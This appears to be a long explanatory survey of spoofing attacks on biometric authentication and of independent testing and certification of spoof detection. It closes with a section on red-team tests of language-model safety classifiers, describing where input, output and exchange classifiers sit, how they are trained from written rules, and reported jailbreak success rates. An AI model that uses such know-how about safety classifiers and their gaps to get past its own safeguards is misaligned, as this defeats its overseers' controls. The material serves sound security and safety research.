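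The belief that habits such as gait and handwriting are hard to copy rested largely on tests with zero-effort impostors, who walked or wrote as they normally would. Other experiments have tested impostors who practise, choose their victims or use machines.

### Handwriting

In *Biometric Authentication Revisited*, Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti collected 11,038 samples of short handwritten phrases from 50 volunteers on tablet computers, which record the pen's position over time. A program computed 36 features of each sample, 15 describing its shape and 21 its timing.

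The template stores an acceptable range for each feature. If $l'$ and $h'$ are the lowest and highest values among the user's enrolment samples and $e$ is a tolerance for normal variation, the range runs from

$$l' - e\,(h' - l' + 1) \quad \text{to} \quad h' + e\,(h' - l' + 1)$$

If a user's phrase is between 40 and 49 pixels high at enrolment and the tolerance is 0.2, the allowed range is 38 to 51 pixels. The system counts each feature outside its range as an error and accepts the sample if there are few enough errors.

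The equal error rate depended heavily on who made the forgeries:

| Source of the forgery | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Other people's normal writing of the same phrase | 5.5% |
| Volunteers who had seen a picture of the target's writing | 6.0% |
| Volunteers who had seen a replay of the pen's movement | 7.9% |
| Nine selected and trained forgers | 20.6% |
| A program | 27.4% |

The nine forgers had shown some talent in the earlier rounds. They learned what such systems measure, imitated only the style of writing that suited them (cursive, block or mixed), and could replay each attempt beside the original before choosing their best. The session took about two hours. Most of their targets came from the ten writers who were easiest to forge, but correcting for this lowered the rate only to 20.0%.

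Even 20.6% understates the danger to a system whose threshold is already set, because that rate assumes a limit of four errors. Had the system kept the limit of seven errors that suited untrained forgers who saw replays, training would have raised the nine forgers' acceptance rate by 47 percentage points for mixed writing, 34 for block and 18 for cursive.

At some thresholds, the normal handwriting of people whose style resembled the target's passed more often than deliberate forgeries by people who had seen the target's writing. Ballard and colleagues think that concentrating on the forgery made the forgers' writing unnatural.

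Their program doesn't have that problem. It had up to 15 samples of the target's handwriting, none of them containing the phrase it had to forge, and worked as follows:

1. It cut the samples into pieces, on average 1.64 characters long, and chose pieces that together spelled the phrase.
2. It lined them up and spaced them as other writers of the same style would.
3. It decided from those writers' habits which letters to join, and returned at the end of a word to dot an i or cross a t, as a cursive writer does.
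4. It filled in the pauses between the pieces from the same writers' timing.

On average, a forgery used fewer than seven of the target's samples. The 27.4% is an average over all the program's forgeries, up to 25 per user and phrase, without selecting the best ones. But the attack needed recordings of how the target's pen had moved. In *Evaluating the Security of Handwriting Biometrics*, the same three researchers replaced those recordings with still images of the target's writing and pen movements typical of the general population. They report that this was enough to build accurate models of a person's handwriting, so a forger may be able to use a discarded letter.

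### Typing

Typing recognition measures how long a person holds each key and how much time passes between one key press and the next. A password of eight characters gives eight hold times and seven intervals. Tey, Gupta and Gao (2013), in *I can be You*, attacked a detector that had done best of 14 in an earlier comparison. For each measurement $t_j$, it knows the user's average $\bar{x}_j$ and typical deviation $d_j$, and it computes

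$$\sum_{j=1}^{15} \frac{|t_j - \bar{x}_j|}{d_j}$$

The detector divides each timing error by the user's normal variation, adds up the results, and rejects the attempt if the sum is above a threshold. An error of 20 milliseconds adds 2 to the sum if the user normally varies by 10 milliseconds, but only 0.4 if she varies by 50.

In the experiment, 84 people each tried to imitate how one of ten victims typed a password. They first typed the same password 200 times in their own way as a baseline. They then practised for at least 30 minutes with a program that showed the victim's average timings, marked their largest errors in red and scored each attempt. About half had an easy password, "serndele", and the rest a harder one, "ths.ouR2".

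| Attempts counted | Easy password accepted | Hard password accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All, before training | 24% | 20% |
| All, during training | 47% | 29% |
| Each person's best 20 in a row | 63% | 42% |

Tey and colleagues treat the last row as the main result because people spend much of a training session experimenting. But picking the best run of 20 afterwards also favors lucky runs, and the baseline was not selected this way. When every attempt is counted, the increase for the hard password could be due to chance. A trained imitator's real chance of success probably lies between the figures in the two rows.

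Training made 16 people worse, and the formula helps to explain why. The imitators knew the victim's averages but not her deviations, so the score they saw was based on plain distance. For example, an imitator's hold time might be off by 10 milliseconds and his interval by 100, where the victim's deviations are 10 and 50. The plain distance is about 100, and the detector's sum is 10/10 + 100/50 = 3. If practice changes the errors to 40 and 20, the plain distance falls to about 45, so his score improves, but the detector's sum rises to 40/10 + 20/50 = 4.4, so he is less likely to be accepted.

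Tey and colleagues then invited back 14 of the best imitators, gave them the deviations as well, offered a bonus and allowed up to two hours. In their best runs of 20 attempts, the detector accepted 99%. These imitators were the most promising sixth of the original group, so the figure doesn't apply to an ordinary thief, though a criminal group could select imitators the same way. In an earlier experiment by Rundhaug with 21 people, feedback brought imitators only 9.7% closer to their victims, and he concluded that imitation was difficult.

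The detector was already weak, accepting about one in five attempts by impostors who were typing normally. One of the 84 participants passed as her victim more than 80% of the time before she had tried to imitate anyone. The attack also requires the password and a record of the victim's timings, from spying software or a stolen database. Someone who has both may not need to practise. Tey and colleagues note that a program could send the keystrokes with the right timing if the system doesn't check that a person is typing, but they didn't study this.

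### Why early attempts to copy a walk failed

Gait seemed to be the hardest habit to imitate. Gafurov, Snekkenes and Bours (2007), in *Spoof Attacks on Gait Authentication System*, attached a motion sensor to the hips of 100 people and recorded 760 walks. When everyone walked normally, the equal error rate was about 13%. Volunteers then studied another person's walk for a limited time and tried to copy it, but this did not clearly improve their chances of being accepted.

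More practice might have produced better imitations. In *Gait analysis*, Stang (2007) gave 13 people live plots of their own movement and a score after each attempt. Some exceeded a 50% match with the target walk, which suggested that people could learn to imitate a gait. But all five target walks came from one person, four of them deliberately abnormal, and later researchers doubted that the score measured success well.

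Mjaaland and others therefore trained gait imitators much harder. Six people had five sessions of about an hour each, with video and discussion of their mistakes, and a seventh practised for about sixty hours over six weeks. None of the six could defeat the system, and the long experiment was inconclusive. *The Plateau* reports that when imitators changed several features of their walk at once, it became uneven and mechanical. Some got worse with practice. In 2017, Muaaz and Mayrhofer tested mime artists, who copy movement professionally. Their best attempt reached a 25% match, but the system required 50%.

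Kumar, Isik and Phoha (2020), in *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)*, point out that these attempts assume two walks that look alike will also produce similar sensor readings. Mjaaland's results contradict this assumption, because some of his imitators looked almost exactly like the target on video while their sensor data remained far from the target's. They said that numerical feedback helped them more than watching, that they couldn't attend to every part of the walk at once, and that they forgot between sessions what they had learned.

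### Treadmills and a dictionary of walks

In an attack first published in 2015, one imitator tried to match the sensor readings of 18 users in turn. He walked on a treadmill, which held his speed steady, and adjusted his step length, step width and how high he lifted his thighs until the numbers computed from his phone's sensor approached the target's.

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tested the same recordings against stronger systems, which used up to four sensors and selected features separately for each user, so the imitator may not have trained on the right ones. The average acceptance rate still rose from 4% to 26%. Because the recordings were the same, both results depend on one talented or lucky person. The size of the 2015 effect is also uncertain, because the 2020 paper gives the acceptance rate after that attack as 43.66% in its text and 38% in a table.

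*Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (Kumar, Isik and Mohan, 2023) describes an attack that doesn't require training for a particular victim. Nine people of different builds walked on a treadmill at many combinations of speed, step and thigh lift, producing 178 recorded patterns. An attacker would find the pattern closest to the victim's and ask the person who made it to walk that way again. Using several people matters because bodies respond differently to the same instruction. For example, walking faster raised one measured feature for one imitator and lowered it for another.

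| Experiment | Users | Imitators | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gafurov and colleagues, 2007 | 100 | Volunteers with little practice | 13% | 13% |
| Mjaaland and others, 2011 | 50 | Seven people with long training | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Muaaz and Mayrhofer, 2017 | 35 | Mime artists | 13% | 13% |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 18 | One person on a treadmill | 4% | 26% |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2023 | 55 | Nine people, 178 patterns | 6% | 59% |

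The last two rows give the share of impostor walks accepted, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The 59% also greatly overstates the threat from a real attacker, who would have to guess the most damaging pattern for each user or be allowed many attempts. The researchers tried all 178 patterns on every user and reported the one that did the most damage.

Chance alone would produce part of the increase. Each pattern supplied about 18 samples. If every sample had an independent 6% chance of acceptance, the best of 178 patterns would typically get four or five of its 18 accepted, or 22% to 28%. The rest of the increase suggests that some walkers' gaits resemble those of some victims, much as a few fingerprints match unusually many people. When the system combined several sensors, the attack did not affect 18 of the 55 users.

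Gafurov's early work had already found this weakness. His volunteers couldn't learn another person's walk, but an impostor who knew which enrolled user walked most like him was a serious threat without any imitation. Even choosing a victim of the same sex improved the odds. *Gait biometrics under spoofing attacks* reports a similar result for systems that recognise a walker's outline on video. Attackers could fool them by choosing a victim of similar build and copying the victim's clothes. Most of the failed experiments had assigned people a target to imitate, which is harder than finding someone they already resemble.

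### Voices and heartbeats

A human mimic can copy an accent, a rhythm and favourite phrases, but he speaks with his own throat and mouth, so he probably faces physical limits like those of the gait imitators. Synthetic speech doesn't have these limits, and it can build new sentences from recorded pieces. Ballard and colleagues borrowed this method for their handwriting program. They cite two early experiments on speaker verification (recognising a person by voice) that reached opposite conclusions. Lindberg and Blomberg found in a small test that synthesised passphrases did not work, while Masuko and others easily defeated the system they tested.

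Attackers have done better in later work. Kassis and Hengartner (2023), in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, made black-box attacks on commercial speaker verification. They removed the traces that detectors look for from cloned speech, and report that the altered speech passed as genuine. The ASVspoof contests test whether detectors can keep up with new speech generators.

The heartbeat is the extreme case, because nobody can learn to reshape the electrical signal of their own heart. Eberz and colleagues (2017), in *Broken Hearted*, recorded people's heart signals and played them electronically to a commercial wristband that recognises its wearer by heartbeat. The wristband often accepted the replayed signals. A trait that no person can imitate may therefore still be easy to replay by machine, and the attacker then needs only a recording.

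## Independent tests and certification of spoof detection

In most experiments so far, the people who invented an attack or a defence also ran the test. Government laboratories, contest organisers and commercial test houses try their own attacks on other people's products, usually without telling the developers exactly which attacks to expect. This independence removes one reason to doubt a good result, but the tests still cover only the attacks that the testers thought of and could afford.

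### Stored pictures, staged scenarios and field operation

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three test designs. In a technology test, the testers run the software on a fixed collection of recordings. Every program gets the same input, the test can be repeated a year later, and tens of thousands of pictures take little more work to process than a few hundred. But the software never controls the camera, and a person who would have moved to a brighter spot and tried again counts as an error. The collection also has to stay secret. Howard and colleagues warn that developers can train on public collections, which makes their products look better than they would be on new data.

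In a scenario test, volunteers come to a laboratory that imitates the real situation and use the system on actual phones, while staff attack it with artefacts. The results therefore reflect the camera, the on-screen instructions and people's mistakes. Such a test costs more, and nobody can repeat it exactly.

An operational test measures a system in real use, with its actual customers, phones and lighting. Testers can't count the successful attacks, though, because the system records a successful impostor as the account holder. They could send in their own attackers, but those attacks would be staged. Howard and colleagues mention operational tests of remote identity services that the Center for Identification Technology Research, a US research centre, ran in 2024, but those focused on differences between demographic groups. Most of the published evidence on resistance to attack therefore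 comes from stored pictures and staged scenarios.

### NIST's test of 82 programs

NIST's 2023 trial was a technology test. For two months, developers anywhere could submit up to two programs free of charge, and 45 developers submitted 82 programs. Ngan and colleagues ran these on NIST's computers against about 20,000 attack pictures of nine types. In a NIST news release, Ngan said the aim was to evaluate what some developers claim their software can detect.

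The developers didn't know which types NIST would use, although public sources describe all of them, so a developer could have prepared for each one. After the trial, NIST disclosed the types that several developers had detected well and kept the others secret. The table gives the share of attack pictures that programs missed when each flagged 1% of genuine users. These are the results for impersonation:

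| Type of attack | Pictures | Best program | Tenth-best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Print or tablet, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Print or tablet, edges cropped out | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |

The last column matters more to a typical buyer than the one before it, since 72 programs did no better than the tenth-best. Most programs missed more than half of the type 4 attacks. The best program also varied by attack type. A program from the Saudi company STCON caught every silicone mask but missed 13% of type 1 attacks and 19% of type 4, so an attacker who knew which product a bank used could choose an artefact it was more likely to miss.

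Cropping the pictures also changed the ranking. A program from the Spanish company Alice Biometrics missed none of the prints and tablets when their edges were visible. When the edges were cropped out, it fell out of the top ten, so it missed roughly 6% or more.

NIST also tested 27 programs on detecting evasion. The best of them missed 62% of type 4 artefacts. The artefacts were the same as in the impersonation test, so much of the difference in results must come from the software. Cyberlink's better program missed 1% of the silicone masks when detecting impersonation and 60% when detecting evasion. Ngan and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that developers build the two functions to detect different kinds of attack.

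Ngan and colleagues found that the combined score of four of the more accurate programs detected every type of impersonation attack better than the best single program did. Presumably the four missed different pictures, so a high score from one could make up for a low score from another. Some programs also did better with video than with still pictures. When set to miss 1% of attacks, a program from Kasikorn Labs in Thailand flagged 19% of genuine users from still pictures but only 2% from videos of the same sessions. But this comparison used only 79 attack videos, and one of the better programs did slightly worse with video.

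The trial covered only software that judges an already captured colour picture or video. It did not test phones with depth or infrared sensors, or apps that ask the user to move. The programs date from early 2023, so their individual error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

### What a test without a single success can prove

NIST reports STCON's result for silicone masks as 0 ± 0, but the zero margin does not make the result certain. The margin comes from bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the observed scores and checks how much the result varies between them. If the program missed none of the 207 pictures, no sample drawn from them can contain a miss, so the margin is zero whatever the program's true error rate is.

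It is more useful to ask how high the true rate could be. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 207 attempts without a success, this gives an upper limit of 1.4%. For 300 attempts it gives 0.99%, so a laboratory whose 300 independent attempts all failed can rule out a success rate much above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%. At 0.5%, an attacker who tried once on each of 200 victims would expect to get into one account.

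The same formula tells a laboratory how many failed attempts it needs to support a claim:

| Claim about the attacker's success rate | Attempts needed, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| Below 7% | 42 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below one in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

At one attempt a minute, 30,000 attempts with an artefact would take 500 hours. To test zero-effort impostors (strangers who don't try to imitate the user), a computer can make that many comparisons between stored pictures in very little time. This is probably part of the reason NIST's login guidelines limit the acceptance rate to one in 10,000 for strangers but 7% for attacks with an artefact.

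All these figures assume independent attempts, but repeated attempts with the same mask are not independent. Suppose a laboratory makes ten masks and tries each one 30 times without success. If a mask either always works or never does, the 290 repeats add no information. The laboratory has then tested only ten masks, and up to 26% of all such masks could work.

Real masks fall somewhere between these extremes. Let $m$ be the number of attempts per mask and $\rho$ the correlation between two attempts with the same mask, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same outcome). Statisticians commonly reduce the number of attempts to an effective number:

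$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.8%. With $\rho = 0.5$, they are equivalent to about 19, and the limit is 14%. The laboratory can't measure $\rho$ from a test in which every attempt failed, because the outcomes don't vary. It should therefore make more masks of more people rather than present the same ones again.

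Even a perfect sample of masks supports conclusions only about similar masks. If a laboratory tests only silicone masks, no number of failed attempts can set an upper limit on how often printed nylon masks would fool the system.

### The trials at the Maryland Test Facility

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since run two trials of commercial products at a test facility in Maryland. The trials covered remote identity checks, in which a person opening an account photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Some systems had passive PAD, which judges a picture or video without asking the user to do anything, while others had active PAD, which relies on challenge and response.

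The first trial, a 2024 demonstration, tested six active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, the volunteers used the active systems live, while the passive systems analysed stored selfies. DHS wanted each system to reject fewer than 3% of genuine users and miss fewer than 3% of attacks. It sorted the attacks into classes A, B and C, in order of increasing sophistication of the artefacts.

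Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the test included more than 1,200 attacks, and that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack they faced. The median system missed 2% of attacks with prints and screens, the simplest kind, but the worst missed 88%. More elaborate artefacts fooled the systems more often. DHS tested each active system on both iPhones and Android phones. Of these twelve combinations, ten met the limit for class A, but only six did for classes B and C.

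No active system met the limit for wrongly rejecting genuine users. Rejection rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, and the error rate for people over 45 was about twice that for younger adults (20% against 9%). Passive systems were easier to use, and nine of the 15 met the limit. The scoring also slightly favoured the systems on security, because DHS counted a failure to respond as an error for genuine users but not for attacks. A system that failed to respond to masks could therefore score well on security without detecting them. This is reasonable for a bank, since the attacker still doesn't get in.

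DHS followed this with the Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025, and the results came out in 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* compares them with two standards, a minimum threshold and a stricter goal. The threshold for wrongly rejecting genuine users was now 5%.

| Systems that met at least the threshold | Active (6 tested) | Passive (12 tested) |
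|---|---|---|
| For genuine users rejected | 2 | 8 |
| For attacks missed | 3 | 1 |

Only one passive system, from the US company Paravision, met the attack threshold. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Only two of the other eleven came close to the threshold, although the passive systems as a group did well at accepting genuine users. The active systems did better against attacks, but the groups were so small that chance could explain the difference.

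One active system let no attack through but rejected about 6% of genuine users, narrowly missing the 5% threshold. An operator concerned mainly with fraud might still prefer it to a system that met both thresholds. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies its maker as Identy.io.

A system that stops every attack in one trial may still be fooled in the next. An active system from Idemia, a French company, stopped every attack in the 2024 demonstration, but the company's entry in the Rally missed 3.3%. This doesn't show that the earlier result was luck, because Idemia may have changed its software and DHS may have used better artefacts.

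Partial results can also mislead. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports Aware's statement that its passive system blocked all class C attacks, which use the most sophisticated artefacts. But the system missed the overall threshold for attacks, which only Paravision's system met. If Aware's statement is right, simpler artefacts got past its system.

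In September 2026, DHS published results for the artefact that had been most successful against the systems in the Rally. The median PAD system detected only 53% of presentations with it, according to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. DHS could identify this artefact only after the test, but a determined attacker can also try several artefacts and keep the best, so the figure gives a better idea of what such an attacker could achieve.

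The matching software rejected 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million attempts. If these were ordinary comparisons between different people, as the large number of attempts suggests, they tested only whether the software can tell people apart. A provider could therefore correctly quote 99.99% for its matcher and 53% for its presentation attack detection (PAD). Even without spoofing, some impostors are more likely to succeed than others. In the 2024 demonstration, impostors from the same demographic group as their victim succeeded ten times as often as random ones.

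DHS also found that about one in four genuine users failed to complete the whole process. The median success rates were 99% for matching, 96% for PAD and 79% for checking the identity document, which multiply to about 75% and so nearly account for the failures. The document check was therefore the main obstacle for genuine users. Relaxing PAD would let at most four percentage points more of them through and could do much more harm to security.

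The two trials don't establish a trend, since they used different systems and thresholds. The public record is also incomplete in a way that makes the industry look better. DHS published the results without company names, and each company decided whether to identify its system. A company whose system missed 88% of prints and screens has little reason to do so. By the time Biometric Update reviewed the 2024 demonstration, only four companies had revealed their results from any part of it.

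DHS plans to test roughly twice a year from now on. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the department is expanding the tests to cover deepfakes and computer-generated identity documents.

### Dim rooms and automatic cameras

Howard and colleagues used the same kind of staged scenario to isolate the effect of capture conditions. They measured how often nine commercial passive systems, eight of which customers were already using in 2024, rejected genuine people. The 634 paid volunteers took selfies on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. About half took them both under office lighting (more than 600 lux) and in near-darkness (at most 20 lux), while a member of staff checked the pictures. All the volunteers also used an app that found the face and took the picture automatically.

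The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. The test allowed 3%, and a system had to stay below this on all three phones:

| Condition | Systems that passed | Worst system's rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff help | 7 of 9 (78%) | 44% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 (44%) | 39% |
| Low light, staff help | 1 of 9 (11%) | 66% |

The 44% in the first row is remarkable because staff checked every picture and the light was good. The vendor had presumably chosen a threshold that gave 1% on its own data, but the threshold didn't work as well for these people and phones. The system with the 66% rate made no errors in office light. In the dark it rejected 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung, so a vendor who tested it only on the Samsung would have largely missed the problem.

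The figure of 11% is harsh, because one poor phone was enough to fail a system. Counting every pairing of system and phone separately, at least 11 of 27 stayed below 3% in low light. To estimate the average effect, Howard and colleagues fitted a model to the odds of an error, meaning the chance that a system rejects a genuine user divided by the chance that it doesn't. Low light multiplied the odds by about four:

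$$\frac{0.014}{1-0.014} \times e^{1.40} \approx 0.058, \qquad \frac{0.058}{1+0.058} \approx 5.4\%$$

A typical system that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 5.4% in the dark. Automatic capture roughly doubled the odds of rejection, which would raise the 1.4% to 2.8%. This effect is less certain than that of low light, because the lamps in that part of the test were also warmer in colour and shone more directly at the face.

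Nobody attacked the systems in this study, so it can't show which of them is secure. A program that accepts everything would have passed in all three conditions. The results bear on security indirectly, because a provider who receives complaints from honest customers in dim rooms will be tempted to loosen the threshold for everyone. The system would then miss more attacks in good light too, where it had been working well. Attackers can also choose their lighting, and finding out whether darkness helps them would require a study with artefacts in low light.

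### Contests for fingerprints, irises and voices

For other traits, much of the independent evidence comes from public contests, which are technology tests. Universities have run the LivDet contests for fingerprints since 2009 and for irises since 2013. Entrants submit programs, and the organisers test them on recordings of live and forged traits, often including kinds of forgery that the entrants couldn't train on.

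Spoof detectors have repeatedly struggled with new forgeries. In the 2021 fingerprint contest, which attracted 23 programs, the organisers tried a new way of making artificial fingers that markedly affected the results. In the 2020 iris contest, the best entry rejected only 0.46% of live irises but missed 59.1% of attacks.

The 2023 iris contest tested eight programs against seven kinds of attack, including computer-generated irises. The organisers ranked the programs by the average of the two error rates, calculated in two ways. When every kind of attack counted equally, the winner's error was 22.15%. When the kinds had different weights, a different program won, with an error of 37.31%. Guessing at random would give 50%. Neither average measures a program's error on the kind of attack that works best against it, which is the only kind an attacker needs.

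The ASVspoof contests do the same for voices. For ASVspoof 5, in 2024, the organisers collected speech from far more people than in earlier contests, in many different acoustic conditions. Contributors first tested their fake speech against substitute detectors, and some of it contained adversarial changes, for the first time in the series. The attacks were therefore closer to those an informed opponent would make than the attacks in the usual fixed collection are.

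The better of the organisers' two reference detectors had an equal error rate of about 29%. The best entrant using only the official training data reached about 8.6%, and the best entrant allowed to add outside data and large pretrained models reached about 2.6%. Large pretrained models helped here, as they had in some face experiments. But the makers of the fake speech had prepared it against older detectors, and the entrants' finished systems were never tested against an attacker who could study them.

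### Phones from the shop

Consumer organisations have run a simple independent test of face unlock by holding a photograph of the owner up to a locked phone. In 2019 the Dutch Consumentenbond unlocked 42 of 110 models this way. In 2023 the British organisation Which? reported that a printed photograph had fooled 19 of the 48 models it had tested since the previous summer.

Unlike most laboratory work, these tests cover the finished product as customers receive it, with its sensor, matcher and default settings. They show that some manufacturers sold face locks that the oldest and cheapest attack could still fool. Most of the phones that failed rely on an ordinary front camera. Many such phones offer face unlock for convenience and ask for a fingerprint or PIN before a payment, which limits the damage.

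Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. A phone that resists one flat photograph may have a good depth sensor or may only look for a blink, and this test can't distinguish the two. The test also doesn't measure how the phone would respond to a mask.

### Standards and certificates

Vendors often advertise compliance with ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. It defines the error rates and how laboratories should report them but sets no pass mark, so a laboratory can follow it perfectly and find that a product misses half of all attacks.

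Its most useful rule is that testers must report the attack error rate separately for each kind of artefact. Suppose a laboratory tries ten kinds 100 times each, and the product stops nine kinds every time but misses half the attempts with the tenth. The overall error rate is 5%, but the separate figures show that an attacker who uses the tenth kind succeeds half the time.

Laboratories and certification schemes set the pass marks. Commercial laboratories such as iBeta in the United States test at numbered levels. The first covers cheap artefacts that almost anyone could make from a photograph, and the higher ones allow more money, time and skill, for instance to make a realistic mask. A first-level certificate is therefore no evidence of resistance to such masks. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* argues that laboratory certification is a baseline and that the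 DHS Rally is the better guide for buyers. Paravision did very well in the Rally, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The results partly support it, however, since 11 of the 12 passive systems missed the attack threshold in a market where certificates are common.

The FIDO Alliance issues its own certificates, based on tests run by laboratories it has accredited. Since 2024 it has had two programmes, one for the biometric part of a login device and the other for face checks in remote identity verification. According to the change log in its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024), an earlier revision added deepfake videos to the attacks at levels A and B, the two lower levels of difficulty. Certification under the rules before that revision didn't require testing with deepfake videos, so a buyer needs to know the version of the requirements as well as the level.

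Developers, rather than the laboratory, may attest some of the figures behind a FIDO certificate. The change log of the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) lists a rate of one in 10,000 among them. If this is the rate at which a system accepts strangers, the reason may be sample size. Supporting a rate that low takes about 30,000 independent attempts by different people with no successes. A laboratory with a few hundred volunteers can't come close to that number, so evaluators have to rely on the developer's larger collection of recordings. The scheme's evaluation of differences between demographic groups is optional.

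NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) set limits for the deployed system, including a 7% limit on successful attacks. The best results from Maryland were below this limit, but the median result for the most successful artefact was above it. A service can meet the limit for every artefact in a laboratory's collection and still fail against a new one, so the guidelines' requirement for a physical device as a second factor protects users more dependably than the limit does.

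None of these PAD results covers injection. The European specification for testing it, CEN/TS 18099, divides an injection attack into the method of getting data into the system, such as a virtual camera, and the picture or video injected. A product can fail against either part. Blocking a known virtual camera stops any deepfake sent through it, however realistic, but a deepfake detector won't stop an attacker who injects a genuine recording of the victim.

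A bank that wants protection against both kinds of attack therefore needs both kinds of test, on the version of the software it uses. Developers update face-recognition software often, and a new network may have different weaknesses from the one the laboratory examined, even though the certificate still shows the same date and level.

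## Red-team tests of safety classifiers

Certification laboratories attack face logins with a fixed set of artefacts, but much of the evidence on classifiers that screen requests to language models comes from red-team tests. A developer or government institute asks people to get forbidden answers out of the system and records how far they get and how long they take. Testers call a successful method a jailbreak. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field such as chemical weapons, because someone without training would need correct answers to many questions in a row.

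### Where the classifiers sit

Developers train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, then place separate classifiers around it. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, and the service cuts the answer off if the score crosses a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that the AI company Anthropic built around its model Claude.

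The output classifier has to judge an unfinished text. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The service can't take back words that the user has already read, so the highest estimate so far decides:

$$p_t = \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

Here $z_s$ is the raw score after token $s$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. If the first four estimates are 0.02, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.30 and the threshold is 0.5, the answer stops at the third token, even though the estimate would have fallen back below the threshold at the fourth.

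Some answers look harmless until you read the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

A probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier. It multiplies each of the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model already computes as it writes, by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

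Training a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation. If a conversation starts with school chemistry and ends with a nerve agent, its label is "harmful", and ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling the opening harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't trigger an alarm, and then weight the penalty at each position by

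$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 1. If the score is −4 in the opening and +2 in the harmful part, a token in the harmful part counts $e^6$, or about 400, times as much. The probe can therefore call the opening harmless at almost no cost.

A cascade runs a classifier that uses little compute first, and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, whose first layer quickly rejected most of the picture. In a safety cascade, the first classifier can raise many false alarms, because an alarm only sends the conversation to the second classifier. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on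 about 10% of the traffic. The cascade therefore used about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything.

In the final version, a probe screens exchanges first. Of 100,000 exchanges, it sends about 5,500 to the second classifier, and the system flags about 50 for refusal. The second classifier examines only the exchanges the probe sends it, so the probe's threshold for sending them has to be low.

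### Training on written rules

Developers of presentation attack detection have to buy or make masks to train on. Anthropic's researchers generate their attacks with language models, starting from a list of written rules that they call a constitution. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an article for general readers, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The training works as follows:

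1. The researchers write rules that describe permitted and forbidden kinds of content.
2. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of every kind.
3. Language models and other programs translate these, reword them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model invents further attacks.
5. The researchers add a large stock of harmless requests and answers.
6. They train a language model on the labelled collection to act as the classifier.

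When a new danger appears, the researchers can write a new rule and generate examples for it. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally became more robust with more training data, more kinds of rewording and a larger underlying model. But the classifier still learns only from attacks that people have described or a model can generate, so new kinds of attack remain difficult for it, as new artefacts are for face detectors.

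### Thousands of hours and a public challenge

Anthropic tested two versions of the first system in different ways:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the rules | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | About 10,000 computer-generated attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attempts succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
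| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added computation | High | 23.7% |

In this study, the red-teaming hours and the low refusal rate come from different versions of the system. The prototype that people attacked refused nearly half of requests on Claude.ai, so its good record partly reflects how much it refused. The later version refused few enough requests to be practical, but it was tested on a fixed set of computer-generated attacks, which can't adapt to the classifier the way a person can.

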